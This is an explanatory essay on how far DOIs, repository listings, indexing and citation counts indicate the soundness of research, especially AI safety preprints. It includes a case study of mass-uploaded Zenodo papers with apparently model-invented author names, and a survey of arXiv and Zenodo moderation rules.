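# DOIs, repositories and citation counts as signs of scientific credibility in AI safety

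## What the markers are, and when a marker is evidence

A credibility marker is a visible feature of a research paper that a reader may take as evidence of its quality. Examples include a permanent identifier, a place on a well-known archive, a listing in Google Scholar and a citation count. A paper can have all of these before any independent researcher has assessed its claims. This happens often in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, because researchers post much of their work online before a journal or conference has reviewed it, and sometimes never submit it to one. Journalists, officials and members of the public also read this work, and most of them cannot check the technical parts.

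How much a marker should sway such a reader depends on how often it appears on sound papers compared with unsound ones.

### From manuscript to citation count

Traditionally, an author sends a manuscript to a journal, where an editor decides whether it merits a closer look. If it does, the editor sends it to a few specialists and uses their reports to accept it, reject it or ask for changes. Peer review is this assessment of a paper by other researchers on behalf of a journal or conference. Scientific journals go back to 1665, but peer review became standard only in the later twentieth century, as Sever recounts in *Biomedical publishing* (2023); *Nature* and *The Lancet* did not routinely consult outside referees until the 1970s.

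Authors can make a manuscript public without a journal by uploading it to a repository, a website that stores and shares research files. Physicists began using arXiv in 1991, and AI researchers now rely on it heavily. Biologists have bioRxiv, social scientists have SSRN, and Zenodo accepts research files from any field. A preprint is a paper made public before or without peer review. According to Physics Today, arXiv holds nearly 3 million preprints and receives roughly 24,000 submissions each month.

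Repositories screen submissions for scope, spam and form, but they don't judge whether the findings are right. On arXiv, volunteer specialists make "quick checks", according to arXiv's page *Volunteer Moderators*. If a moderator sees no problem, they take no action and arXiv posts the paper. Sever estimates that a preprint server spends on the order of $10 on a paper, while a journal that does rigorous editorial assessment, verifies ethics and runs peer review spends on the order of $1,000, largely on staff.

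A DOI, or digital object identifier, usually comes next. It is a registered string that redirects to an item's current location online, with a prefix for the publisher and a suffix for the item. The repository registers the DOI through an agency such as Crossref or DataCite and deposits metadata with it, including the title, authors, dates, type and references. Authors hardly notice this process. Software generates the suffix for every bioRxiv preprint (openRxiv, *Understanding DOIs for preprints*, 2025). arXiv assigns a DOI when it announces the paper, and nobody can obtain one in advance (arXiv help page, *Availability of submissions*). SSRN gives qualifying preprints a DOI and pays the fee itself (SSRN help page, *What is a DOI and how does it help my research?*).

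Search services and other databases then add the paper to their records, which is called indexing. Google Scholar is the index most outsiders know. When later papers cite this one, the citations enter a citation graph, a database of which papers cite which. People use these databases to produce citation counts, rankings and maps of the literature. A preprint can go through all these steps without peer review.

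Sever, writing mainly about biomedicine, reports that more than 70 per cent of preprints eventually appear in peer-reviewed journals, typically with only minor differences from the posted version. A new preprint's lack of review therefore counts little against it. Occasionally, review comes before posting. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that arXiv now relies on outside peer review before it will host survey articles and position papers in computer science, because AI "paper factories" had made them so easy to produce.

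### Why outsiders need markers

A reader who could rerun the experiments would have little use for these markers. Other readers face the problem that the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes in *Experts* (2001), which is how a layperson can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe while remaining a layperson. Broadly, the layperson can judge either the issue or the experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later challenge to Goldman's framing, still accepts that judging the issue oneself is unpromising, since training gives the experts a large advantage.

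Goldman separates esoteric statements, whose truth a layperson cannot determine, from exoteric ones, which a layperson may be able to check. "This training method makes the model less likely to deceive its users" is esoteric for nearly everybody, while "This paper has a DOI" is exoteric, because a reader can check it with one click. Markers are attractive because they are easy to check, but a marker is useful only if it has some connection to the esoteric claim the reader wants to assess.

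Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use: how well the experts argue against each other, how many other experts agree, what other experts think of their competence, what interests they have, and how often they have been right before. Some of this evidence takes no technical knowledge to check. Anyone can look up who funded a paper, for example, and Goldman cites a study of cancer-drug research in which 38 per cent of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug-company funding. Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess now may become one that anyone can check later. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day ordinary people will know whether it happened and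 who predicted it. They can check a dated forecast about AI in the same way once its date arrives.

Credentials belong with the opinions of other experts. On Goldman's account, a degree carries weight because established authorities have satisfied themselves that the holder knows the field's methods and basic facts. This suggests asking of any marker on a paper who checked the work and what they checked. A careful journal accepts a paper after specialists have examined its claims, but a paper can get a DOI without anyone doing so. Crossref itself has tried to discourage people from treating a DOI as a mark of quality. On its blog, *Beyond the DOI to richer metadata* (Ondis, 2016) calls a DOI "a tool, not a badge of honor" and adds that it signals the owner's own view of the content, namely that the owner would like formal citations and thinks the content worth making persistent.

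Goldman notes in passing that the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher classes credentials such as degrees and work experience as "unearned authority". The term distinguishes trust based on a person's standing from trust based on their record of getting things right. Similarly, a paper's credibility is unearned to the extent that readers trust it more because of a marker that owes little to the soundness of the work, even if the paper is correct.

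### When a signal separates good from bad

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence modeled when a visible feature can carry information about a hidden one. In his model, an employer cannot see how productive applicants are before hiring them. The employer can see indices, which applicants cannot change, and signals, which they can acquire by spending money, time or effort. Spence's main example of a signal is education. A DOI would count as one too.

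In Spence's example, half the applicants will produce 1 unit of value for the employer and half will produce 2, and education doesn't change what anyone produces. Getting an amount *y* of education costs the weaker applicants *y* in effort and the stronger ones *y*/2. The employer guesses that anyone with at least a threshold amount, *y*\*, is strong, and pays that person 2 and everyone else 1. Reaching the threshold therefore earns an applicant 1 extra unit, which is worth the effort for weaker applicants only if *y*\* is below 1, and for stronger ones only if it is below 2. With any threshold between 1 and 2, only the strong get educated, and the employer's guess is right. At a threshold of 1.5, the weak would spend 1.5 to gain 1, while the strong would spend 0.75.

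This stops working if education is equally easy for everyone to get, because weak applicants will then get as much of it as strong ones, and the employer can't use it to tell them apart.

Spence shows that a useless signal can become a stable requirement, which fits DOIs rather well. Suppose an employer believes that anyone without the education is weak and that anyone with it is just an average applicant. The wage is then 1 without it and 1.5 with it. If reaching the threshold costs even weak applicants only 0.4, everyone gets the education, because it raises their wage by 0.5. The employer then sees only educated applicants, half of them weak, as expected, so experience never corrects the belief. Education conveys no information here, but an applicant without it would still be paid less.

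Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues applied the same theory to journals, and their version shows that a fee can sort papers even when everyone pays the same one. In *Honest signaling in academic publishing* (2021), a high-ranking journal accepts good papers with probability *P*ₕ and bad papers with the lower probability *P*ₗ. Publishing there is worth *B*, publishing in a low-ranking journal is worth *b*, and submitting to the high-ranking journal costs *C*. Authors send it only their good papers when

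*P*ₕ(*B* − *b*) > *C* > *P*ₗ(*B* − *b*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing in the better journal is worth 10 units more and that it accepts 60 per cent of good papers and 10 per cent of bad ones. The expected gain from submitting is then 6 units for a good paper and 1 for a bad one, so any submission cost between 1 and 6 units deters only the bad ones. This fails if submission is free, because every paper is then worth submitting. It also fails if the journal's reviewers cannot tell good papers from bad, because then no cost can separate them.

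"Harder for the bad to obtain" can therefore mean that bad work needs more money or effort to get the marker, or that it is more likely to be refused. A preprint's DOI barely meets either condition, because it is free to the author and the decision to post the preprint does not depend on whether the results are right.

Venues can add deterrents to weak submissions. Tiokhin and colleagues find that a cap on how many times an author may submit a paper works even when each submission is free, because a try at one journal uses up a chance elsewhere. ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, has adopted a similar limit for 2027, but per author. Nobody may submit more than 20 papers, and people who have never published at a major conference in AI or a neighbouring field may submit only one. On arXiv, authors who post unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension, as CERN Courier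 (2026) reported. Signs of such output include hallucinated references, which are model-generated citations to works that do not exist. The rule poses little risk to careful authors. It may make a paper's presence on arXiv slightly better evidence that somebody read the manuscript through, though not that its argument is sound.

A marker also has to be hard to fake. *Signaling the trustworthiness of science* (Jamieson, McNutt and colleagues, 2019) lists this among five properties of a strong signal, and suggests linking to a certification that someone other than the signaller can readily verify. The words "peer reviewed" on a website do not meet that standard. Predatory journals charge fees and claim peer review that they do not properly carry out, and no independent body certifies the quality of anyone's reviewing. They have a reason to make the claim because many people value peer review.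 In a survey of 1,253 American adults that the paper reports, 55 per cent said that publication in a peer-reviewed journal matters when they decide whether to believe a finding.

In Spence's model, the employer sees only signals and indices. Readers of research are more like the buyers in *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017), which extends the model to buyers who differ in how well informed they are about quality. A specialist can skim the methods and mostly ignore the DOI, while readers who can assess less of the work directly have to rely more on the marker.

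### The arithmetic of a marker

All of this fits into one line of probability theory:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds that a claim is sound are the probability that it is sound divided by the probability that it is not. The prior odds are those before the reader notices the marker, and the posterior odds are those afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the rate at which the marker appears on sound work divided by the rate at which it appears on unsound work. If the ratio is 1, the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

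All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 papers make a sound central claim. A paper picked at random then has a 20 per cent chance of being sound, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that 95 per cent of the sound papers have a DOI, as do 90 per cent of the unsound ones. The likelihood ratio for having a DOI is 95/90, or about 1.06, which raises the odds to about 0.26 and the probability to about 21 per cent. Now suppose that the paper has instead passed a more demanding check, such as an outside team's attempt to reproduce the main result, which 60 per cent of sound papers and 10 per cent of unsound ones pass. The likelihood ratio is then 6, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.5 and the probability from 20 to 60 per cent.

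| Invented example | Sound papers with it (of 200) | Unsound papers with it (of 800) | Chance of soundness with it | Chance of soundness without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI | 190 | 720 | about 21% | about 11% |
| Demanding check | 120 | 80 | 60% | 10% |

The last column shows that having a DOI barely raises the probability that a paper is sound, while lacking one cuts it nearly in half. Only 10 sound papers and 80 unsound ones have no DOI, so a paper without one has a 10 in 90 chance of being sound. The probabilities must average 20 per cent across all 1,000 papers, so if they rise slightly for 910 papers, they must fall sharply for the other 90. Spence's useless job requirement had the same effect, since having the education earned nobody more than an average wage, but lacking it was costly.

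How much the lack of a DOI should lower a reader's confidence in a paper depends on why the DOI is missing. An AI company or think tank may publish a report on its own website without registering a DOI, for reasons unrelated to the report's quality. If sound and unsound papers lacked DOIs equally often, a missing DOI would not be evidence against a paper.

Markers tend to arrive together, and a marker that follows automatically from another adds no further evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader starts with odds of 0.25 (a 20 per cent chance) and thinks a place on arXiv doubles them. If the DOI and the Google Scholar listing follow automatically once the paper is on arXiv, the odds rise to 0.5, or a 33 per cent chance. A reader who doubled the odds again for each of those two markers would reach 2, or a 67 per cent chance, which is too high.

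Goldman makes the same point about people. When a second expert, Y, agrees with a first, X, about a hypothesis, the combined likelihood ratio is X's own ratio multiplied by the probability that Y agrees with X if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability that Y agrees with X if it is false. If Y repeats whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y follows X 80 per cent of the time, regardless of whether the hypothesis is true. Ten thousand such followers of a guru therefore provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

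Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle is open to doubt when applied to people, because someone who chooses a leader to follow may have chosen well, and the choice could then be slight evidence. A DOI that software issues to every paper on posting involves no such choice. Citations are harder to classify, because some people who cite a paper have read it closely and others have copied the reference from somebody else's list.

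## What a DOI certifies

To register a DOI, an organisation sends a registration agency a string of characters, a web address and a set of metadata, but not the paper itself. Crossref, which runs the largest registry of DOIs for research, keeps no copies of the works listed there, as a member of its support staff explains in *Persistence*, a collection of Crossref blog posts. The agency therefore can't judge whether a paper's claims are right.

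### How registration works

DataCite's *DOI Basics* gives the example 10.1000/182, in which the prefix is 10.1000 and the suffix is 182. Two organisations can both use the suffix 182 without a clash because their prefixes differ. Readers usually see a DOI as a link that begins with doi.org, the address of a server that redirects them.

The organisation that registers a DOI makes up the suffix or has software generate it. Almost any string will do, but Crossref's *Constructing your DOIs* recommends a random one, because a date or a journal's initials might later prove wrong, and nobody can correct a DOI after registration. The prefix shows who first registered the DOI and stays the same if another publisher buys the journal, so it can mislead readers about who publishes the journal now.

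Crossref's software checks members' deposits only against other records. A deposit fails if its journal title differs from the one already on file, and two DOIs with matching bibliographic details trigger a warning. Crossref's support staff can't tell whether the two records describe the same article, because they don't know the member's content.

Clicking a DOI link takes the browser first to the doi.org server, which looks up the current web address and sends the browser there. The reader arrives at a landing page with the title, the authors and usually a link to the file. If the publisher moves its website, it gives the registration agency the new address, and existing citations keep working.

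Publishers can also change the rest of the record, and Crossref doesn't charge for this. The publisher resubmits the full metadata, which overwrites the old version, and any field left out becomes blank. According to *How permanent are metadata for research data* (2024), people who manage research data expect descriptions to change as they improve them. The title, authors and dates a reader sees today may therefore differ from those the publisher first deposited.

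### Who can get one, and for how much

Crossref admits organisations "that produce professional and scholarly materials and content". Crossref's *Become a member* interprets this broadly. In most cases, an organisation is eligible if others are likely to cite its work in research and it considers that work part of the evidence trail. Members promise to deposit accurate metadata, keep a working landing page for each DOI and do their best to have an outside archive preserve the content. These duties concern the upkeep of the record, so an organisation could meet all of them while publishing nonsense.

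Crossref membership is cheap for a small publisher. The lowest annual fee was US$275 until January 2026, when Crossref (2026) added a US$200 tier for members whose publishing revenue and publishing expenses are each under US$1,000 a year. Members also pay a one-off fee for each DOI. More than half of members join through a sponsor and pay Crossref no membership fee, although the sponsor may charge them. Members in the poorest countries pay Crossref nothing. Crossref has more than 24,500 members, according to a billing notice (Crossref, 2026).

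Unlike the submission cost in the model by Tiokhin and colleagues, DOI fees can't sort good papers from bad, because a member who pays can expect to get the DOI whatever the paper's quality.

Crossref can expel a member for fraudulent or misleading use of DOIs or metadata. But its terms let it keep the records the member already deposited, so expulsion doesn't remove a paper's DOI.

A single author doesn't need a membership. Zenodo, which the physics laboratory CERN and the European open-science organisation OpenAIRE created, is free to use, according to OpenAIRE's *What is the catch all repository Zenodo*. The author uploads a file, fills in a form and clicks "Publish", and within seconds Zenodo registers a DOI with DataCite. Zenodo's guide to the form, *Create new upload*, shows how much of the resulting record is the depositor's own account:

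| Item in a Zenodo record | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Title and type of work | The depositor |
| Authors | The depositor, who can find them in ORCID, a registry of researchers, or type the names by hand |
| Publication date | The depositor, though the form starts with the day on which the draft was begun |
| Publisher | The depositor, who can replace the default, "Zenodo", with the name of an earlier publisher |
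| Date of DOI registration | DataCite's system |

Zenodo validates an ORCID number if the depositor supplies one, but the depositor can also enter a name without a number. The depositor can edit the metadata at any time after publication. The registration date is the only item in the table that the depositor can't type in.

### Crossref's warnings

Readers had some reason to associate DOIs with serious research. Publishers founded Crossref so that their articles could link to one another reliably, and almost all serious scholarly publishers joined. For a while, a paper with a DOI usually came from one of them.

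Geoffrey Bilder argued on Crossref's blog, using figures from 2012, that the association between DOIs and scholarly work was an accident and would weaken. He criticised the "cargo-cult practice" of treating the mere presence of a DOI as a sign of authority. The post opened with a list of DOIs chosen to break this habit. Two came from a registry of films and television programmes that uses DOIs to manage its supply chain. Bilder asked how a DOI could indicate scholarliness if pornographic films can have one.

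Other examples on the list show that one article can have several DOIs. In one case, the author's version had a DataCite DOI from the repository Figshare, while the published version had a Crossref DOI. Bilder considers this legitimate, since the two versions differ and people may want to cite either. In other cases, two agencies had registered separate DOIs for what looked like identical articles. Crossref can look for duplicates among its own records but not across the 12 agencies that now register DOIs. A reader who finds a claim under two DOIs may therefore have found one paper twice, and a DOI alone doesn't show whether a copy is the published version.

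Some strings that look like DOIs aren't registered. Bilder describes a prefix whose owner had registered only 349 DOIs by November 2012. In September of that year, people tried to follow links with that prefix 378,790 times, and 377,001 attempts failed.

Bilder was in effect predicting that the DOI would become weaker evidence as more kinds of people used it for more kinds of things. Crossref staff have since repeated the warning, including Ondis in 2016. Crossref now says in its documentation that a DOI "does not signify any value or accuracy of the thing it locates".

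Both point readers towards the metadata instead, which may include the funder, the authors' ORCID numbers or a clinical trial's registration number. This is better advice, because readers can check these details elsewhere. But the publisher writes the metadata, and Ondis admits that too much of it arrives with missing, incomplete or duplicated fields. A funder's name in the record is an unverified claim by the publisher unless somebody has checked it with the funder.

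Blog posts now get DOIs too. In June 2025, Lena Stoll announced on Crossref's blog that all its posts, including old ones, had DOIs. Crossref uses Rogue Scholar, a service that Martin Fenner launched in 2023 to archive scholarly blogs. Rogue Scholar reads a blog's feed, stores the full text of each post and registers its DOI and metadata. Stoll reasonably argues that researchers put useful commentary and early work on blogs, and that it may vanish without archiving. Rogue Scholar registers Crossref's posts as "posted content", the category that Crossref also uses for preprints. Crossref had no separate label for blogs at the time, though it planned to add one.

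### What lasts

A DOI is supposed to be persistent, but Bilder points out that "persistent" doesn't mean "permanent", and that an ordinary user can't tell a DOI expected to be useful for five years from one meant to last three hundred.

A DataCite DOI record can be deleted only while it is a draft, before the DOI is registered. If a repository later has to withdraw the paper, it can change the DOI's status from "findable" to "registered", as DataCite's *DOI States* describes. The link still works, but the record no longer appears in DataCite's public search. The repository should then point the link to a tombstone page, a notice that the work has been removed. DataCite's *Best Practices for Tombstone Pages* recommends including the full citation, the DOI and the reason for the removal.

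Zenodo changed its deletion rules in December 2025. According to OpenAIRE's *Zenodo Introduces a New Way to Manage and Correct Published Records* (2025), depositors can now delete their own records within 30 days of publication without asking anyone. After that, they have to send a short justification to Zenodo's support team for review. Zenodo leaves a tombstone page in both cases, which is good for the scholarly record because citations of a withdrawn work still lead somewhere. But the DOI looks the same in a reference list whether it leads to a paper or a tombstone, so readers have to click it to find out.

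A DOI does not guarantee that the paper itself survives. Eve (2024), in *Digital Scholarly Journals Are Poorly Preserved*, looked up 7,438,037 works with Crossref DOIs in the holdings of several large digital archives. At least one archive held 4,342,368 of them, or 58 per cent. Eve found no archived copy of another 2,056,492, or 28 per cent, and excluded the remaining 14 per cent because they were too recent, were not journal articles or had inadequate date information. Without the excluded works, nearly a third seemed to have no preserved copy.

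Eve also graded the publishers. Only 204 Crossref members, just under 1 per cent, demonstrably kept more than three-quarters of their content in three or more archives. Another 6,982, about a third, seemed to have no adequate archiving arrangements, even though Crossref's membership terms require them to make their best efforts to archive their content. If one of those publishers closes, its DOIs stop leading to its papers, and Crossref may redirect them to a page for defunct DOIs.

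The true figures may be better than this. Eve didn't check every archive and left out university repositories, so "unpreserved" here means that Eve couldn't confirm preservation. *Crossref DOIs, persistent discovery, and the digital preservation of 7.5 million items* also sampled about 1,000 works from each Crossref member, so small publishers, which tended to do worse, count for much more in the sample than in the whole registry.

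Preservation also has little to do with whether a work is correct. Zenodo stores its files in CERN's data centre and intends to keep them for as long as CERN exists. An unreviewed upload there may well outlast a carefully reviewed article in a small journal that has no archive.

### The ghost authors on Zenodo

In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) identified 1,655 Zenodo records that had genuine, working DOIs but apparently invented authors, journals that don't seem to exist and false publication dates.

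The investigation began with the few names that language models tend to reuse for fictional experts. Brzozowski and Chung measured this tendency by sending sets of 30 prompts to versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. When asked for a single expert, Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez in about two-thirds of its answers. When asked for a pair, it paired Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen in 7 of 30 answers (23 per cent). Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to use Aris Thorne, often with Lena Petrova, while the GPT models used Elara Voss less consistently and did not regularly pair her with anyone. Thirty prompts is a small sample, but enough to show a tendency this strong.

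Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that some of these names belong to real people, so a name alone proves nothing. They searched for each name, then looked for a real person with that name in the stated field and at the stated institution.

They searched Zenodo by journal instead, using two titles from the papers they had already collected, *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*. Neither title had an exact match in Crossref. The search returned 1,661 records. Six were legitimate copies of papers from a real journal with a similar name, and each had the publisher's DOI. The other 1,655 had only a Zenodo DOI, and none linked to a published version elsewhere.

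Then they compared each record's "published" date with its "registered" date. DataCite's *What is the difference between the "created", "registered" and "published" date* explains the distinction. The published date comes from the metadata, so it is whatever the depositor entered. The registered date is the day the DOI went live, and DataCite's system records it. Anyone can request both from DataCite's public database. The depositors' dates for the 1,655 records ran from 2020 to 2023, but DataCite's server had recorded registration dates in March or April 2026 for 99 per cent of them.

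Brzozowski and Chung count 991 uploads in March and 666 in April, after one or two a month through 2025. The monthly figures add up to 1,657, slightly more than the total, so at least one number must be a little off. Either way, somebody uploaded an average of more than 25 papers a day for two months, which suggests they used a script.

The gap between the dates doesn't prove deliberate backdating on its own, although Brzozowski and Chung say it does. Zenodo asks for the date on which a work first became public, so a researcher who uploads a 2021 article in 2026 should enter 2021. Where *PublicationYear* has no standard value, DataCite suggests the year that would be preferred for citation, which leaves room for judgement. A library moving its back catalogue to Zenodo would also produce old dates and a sudden burst of uploads. These records are suspicious because the earlier publication can't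 be found. A genuine copy of a 2021 article should be traceable to a journal that published it in 2021.

The two journals do have websites, which offer PDFs and list real serial numbers as the journals' own, one of which belongs to *Functional Materials*, a legitimate Chinese journal. The sites also print their own DOIs, which do not resolve because nobody registered them. The author names make it hard to believe that the papers sat on these sites for years before somebody copied them to Zenodo, though it is conceivable. Elena Vasquez is the most frequent author in the set, with 77 papers dated 2020 to 2023, although Brzozowski and Chung had not searched for the name there. The earliest Claude version they tested dates from May 2025, and they found that the previous generation preferred a different name, Elena Rodriguez.

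The names are weaker evidence against the rest of the set. Those 77 papers are less than 5 per cent of the total, and the tested models didn't favour the names of any of the other most frequent authors. Eight Italian-sounding names do appear on exactly 17 papers each, which would be a strange coincidence among real researchers. But Brzozowski and Chung can't rule out that a few of the names they classify as ghosts belong to real people. The case against the 1,655 records as a group therefore rests mainly on the journals, the dates and the missing links.

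Zenodo gave whoever was behind the uploads DOIs that work, unlike those on the fake journal sites, which fail when a reader clicks on them. *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors* lists AI-generated content without a verifiable basis in human research as unsuitable for the repository, but the records still went online.

Brzozowski and Chung found the same names on ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers that gave these papers public pages but no DOIs. They collected 436 publication records there. One profile, verified through an email address at a Nigerian university, listed 35 papers on subjects from oil refining to medical imaging, with no citations. One of its papers listed as authors both Aris Thorne, a name Gemini often generates, and Elena Vasquez, a name Claude often generates.

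To see when such papers appeared, they counted ResearchGate pages on which the ghosts' surnames occurred together, and compared them with pages for ordinary surnames of similar origin, such as Ramirez for Vasquez. The count for ordinary surnames stayed between 2 and 11 pages a month from 2024 to 2026. The count for ghost surnames started at a similar level, rose sharply in December 2025 and reached 62 pages in April 2026. The searches for ordinary surnames covered only one page of search results, while those for ghost surnames covered three by default. That could exaggerate the difference, but it doesn't readily explain why only the count for ghost surnames rose sharply.

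By May 2026, Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, had indexed none of the 1,655 Zenodo records, and Brzozowski and Chung saw no sign that the records had entered the "cited by" lists of real papers. But the DOIs were all active, so any service that collects DataCite's metadata could have picked them up. Semantic Scholar had already indexed other ghosts. It listed two papers by Elara Voss, one with a legitimate DOI from a conference in North Macedonia.

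## What repositories check before they host a paper

The papers from fake journals that appeared on Zenodo in 2026 broke several of its rules, but Zenodo still gave them DOIs. They might have been harder to post on arXiv, where someone who knows the field is supposed to look at each paper before it goes public.

| Repository | Who may post | Who checks, and when | What it turns away | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
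| arXiv | Registered authors, who usually need an endorsement in a new field | Volunteer specialists and software, before posting | Papers outside its fields, papers with no original research, careless or fraudulent work | Yes, on posting |
| Zenodo | Anyone, except for military research | Software and non-specialist moderators, sometimes after posting | Spam, non-research, AI output with no human research behind it | Yes, within seconds |
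| SocArXiv (on OSF) | Authors with a public ORCID profile | Volunteers from the social sciences, before posting | Summaries with nothing new, fake references, pseudonyms | Yes |
| SSRN | Anyone with an account | Staff, before posting | Work that isn't scholarly | Yes, if the paper qualifies |
| Preprints.org | Anyone with an account | Staff, before posting | Work without basic scientific content | Yes |
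| ResearchGate | Members | Usually nobody before posting | Little, unless someone complains | Not automatically |

Two publishers, Elsevier and MDPI, run SSRN and Preprints.org respectively. Staff at both repositories check that a submission is recognisable as research, which is a much weaker check than peer review. ResearchGate members can add papers to their own profiles without waiting for a moderator, which helps explain how so many papers by suspected ghost authors got there. The Open Science Framework (OSF) is a general platform for research files, and it also hosts preprint services, such as SocArXiv, that have their own moderators.

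### Zenodo

Zenodo tries to host research that has no other repository available, including work by people without a university affiliation. According to its help page *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?*, it "does not assess the scientific correctness or quality of submissions" and leaves that to peer reviewers and other experts. It does try to keep out spam, which it defines as unsolicited, irrelevant or deceptive content.

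Zenodo uses both a software classifier and human moderators to look for spam. The classifier can approve, moderate or block users before or after they publish. According to *How does Zenodo deal with spam?*, it combines rules of thumb, open data sources and machine-learning models trained on uploads that people labelled. The moderators aren't experts in the subjects they see, so they can't judge the science either. Zenodo instead lets experts set up "communities", collections that they curate in their own field, and a reader who finds a paper in one can at least ask who runs it.

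Zenodo's advice to honest depositors, *What can I do to avoid spam detection?*, gives a fair idea of what the classifier responds to. An institutional email address counts strongly in a user's favour, because Zenodo gets very little spam from people who have one and a lot from users of Gmail, Outlook and similar services. It also helps to have:

- a specific title, of the kind a research paper would have, and not "10 ways to ..."
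- proper author names, with affiliations and ideally ORCID numbers
- a descriptive abstract that isn't too long or full of links
- links to related research and to the grant that paid for it.

Most of these features show that an upload looks like research. A language model can produce a specific title, a tidy abstract, an author and an affiliation in seconds. An institutional email address is harder to get because an institution has to issue it, but the ResearchGate profile with 35 papers and one or two ghost co-authors had one too. A hobbyist with a correct result, a Gmail account and a vague title would look more suspicious than a careful fraud. The classifier may be good at finding spam, but its output has little to do with whether a paper is correct.

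Zenodo also keeps a safelist of users. Until a user is on it, Zenodo limits the visibility of their records, for example by keeping them out of search engines. According to *What are the criteria for a user to be safelisted?*, Zenodo adds each user once they have uploaded something that neither the software nor a moderator identifies as spam, and this is not a review of quality.

Finding a Zenodo paper through Google therefore suggests only that Zenodo didn't consider its uploader a spammer. A paper that Google doesn't show may be its uploader's first. Its DOI works in the meantime, so the author can put the link in a reference list or on social media. Zenodo safelists users rather than papers, so one ordinary upload can make an author's later ones easier to find.

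Zenodo also doesn't want content from journal publishers that invent editorial boards or falsely claim peer review. It objects to publishers uploading their journals in bulk to get free archiving and indexing, often to avoid paying for DOIs. Journals have to ask before uploading in bulk, and Zenodo does help some, such as those run by academic institutions that have no hosting of their own. The backdated records look like a clear breach of the rule on bulk uploads, but a moderator who sees one paper at a time could easily miss that hundreds of them belong together.

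Zenodo's *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors* allows authors to use AI for editing, translation, code, data analysis and literature searches, provided that they check the results. It rules out papers that somebody produced by prompting a model without doing further research, and it doesn't let anyone list an AI tool as an author. Depositors should disclose substantial AI use, but Zenodo won't remove a record merely because they didn't, so a paper that doesn't mention AI may still have relied heavily on it.

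A non-specialist probably couldn't apply this test reliably, because a file doesn't show whether an experiment took place. Zenodo's list of warning signs includes fabricated references and internal contradictions, which a patient moderator could find. It also includes speculative claims that the author presents as established, without evidence, peer review or earlier publication. Spotting those claims takes something close to the scientific judgement that Zenodo disclaims. This would be especially difficult in AI safety, where serious researchers also write about systems that don't exist yet.

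### arXiv

arXiv begins by checking the author. Someone who wants to post in a field for the first time usually needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in that field. Until January 2026, an email address at a reputable university or research institute was enough. Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who then chaired arXiv's editorial council, linked the change to a rising number of fraudulent submissions, as Library Learning Space (2026) reported. Some authors can still get an endorsement automatically. In mathematics, according to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page, an author may qualify with an institutional email address plus a claimed share in a paper that a co-author submitted.

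arXiv endorsers must have posted a certain number of papers in the field within the past five years. arXiv asks them to know the author or see the paper, and to refuse anyone who doesn't know the field's basic facts. They don't have to read the paper closely or verify its results. In Goldman's terms, an endorsement is a small credential, because someone competent has vouched for the author's general knowledge. But arXiv keeps the endorser's name private, so readers can't judge how much weight to give the endorsement. An author who has already posted in the field doesn't need another endorsement for the next paper.

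The paper then goes to an arXiv moderator, a volunteer with an advanced degree in the field. Besides rejecting spam and bad formatting, moderators can decline a paper if it lacks originality or significance, contains falsified or plagiarised material, or needs a lot of revision. Since February 2026 authors have had to supply a full English text, partly because moderators had trouble judging papers in other languages, as Wijers told Physics Today. ArXiv's moderators make some judgements about substance and know more about the subject than Zenodo's do, but they don't spend long on each paper.

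Until recently, moderators could learn quite a lot about a paper from a short look. Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who co-founded arXiv, told *Nature* that they used to gauge a paper by how well it engaged with the relevant literature and methods. Machine-written papers can now do this convincingly. In remarks that the blog post *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) reproduces, Ginsparg said that moderators often can't identify such papers from the abstract, or even by skimming the full text, and called this an "existential threat" to the system. The same *Nature* article describes a test by Raphael Wimmer, a computer scientist at the University of Regensburg. Using an OpenAI writing tool called Prism, Wimmer took 54 seconds to write up an experiment that never happened.

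arXiv has responded with a series of new rules. The first, from October 2025, applies to review articles and position papers in computer science. Under *Attention Authors* (2025), a journal or conference has to accept them after peer review before arXiv will consider them. Authors have to send proof of acceptance, and without it arXiv will probably reject the paper, as The Decoder reported. arXiv complained that many of the articles it was getting were "little more than annotated bibliographies", according to the technology site 404 Media.

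A position paper on how governments should regulate AI, posted to arXiv's computer science section after the rule change, should have passed peer review somewhere, while an experimental paper in the same section need not have. Many readers would probably guess the opposite, since the experimental paper looks more scientific. The rule doesn't cover older position papers or those in arXiv's other sections.

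In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who then chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced on X a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output, according to the trade publication Research Information. Hallucinated references count as proof, and so do leftover remarks from the model, such as a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Dietterich reasoned that if the authors didn't check what the model wrote, nobody can trust anything else in the paper. That seems right, but clean references don't show that the author checked the results, because a dishonest author can have software verify the references before submitting.

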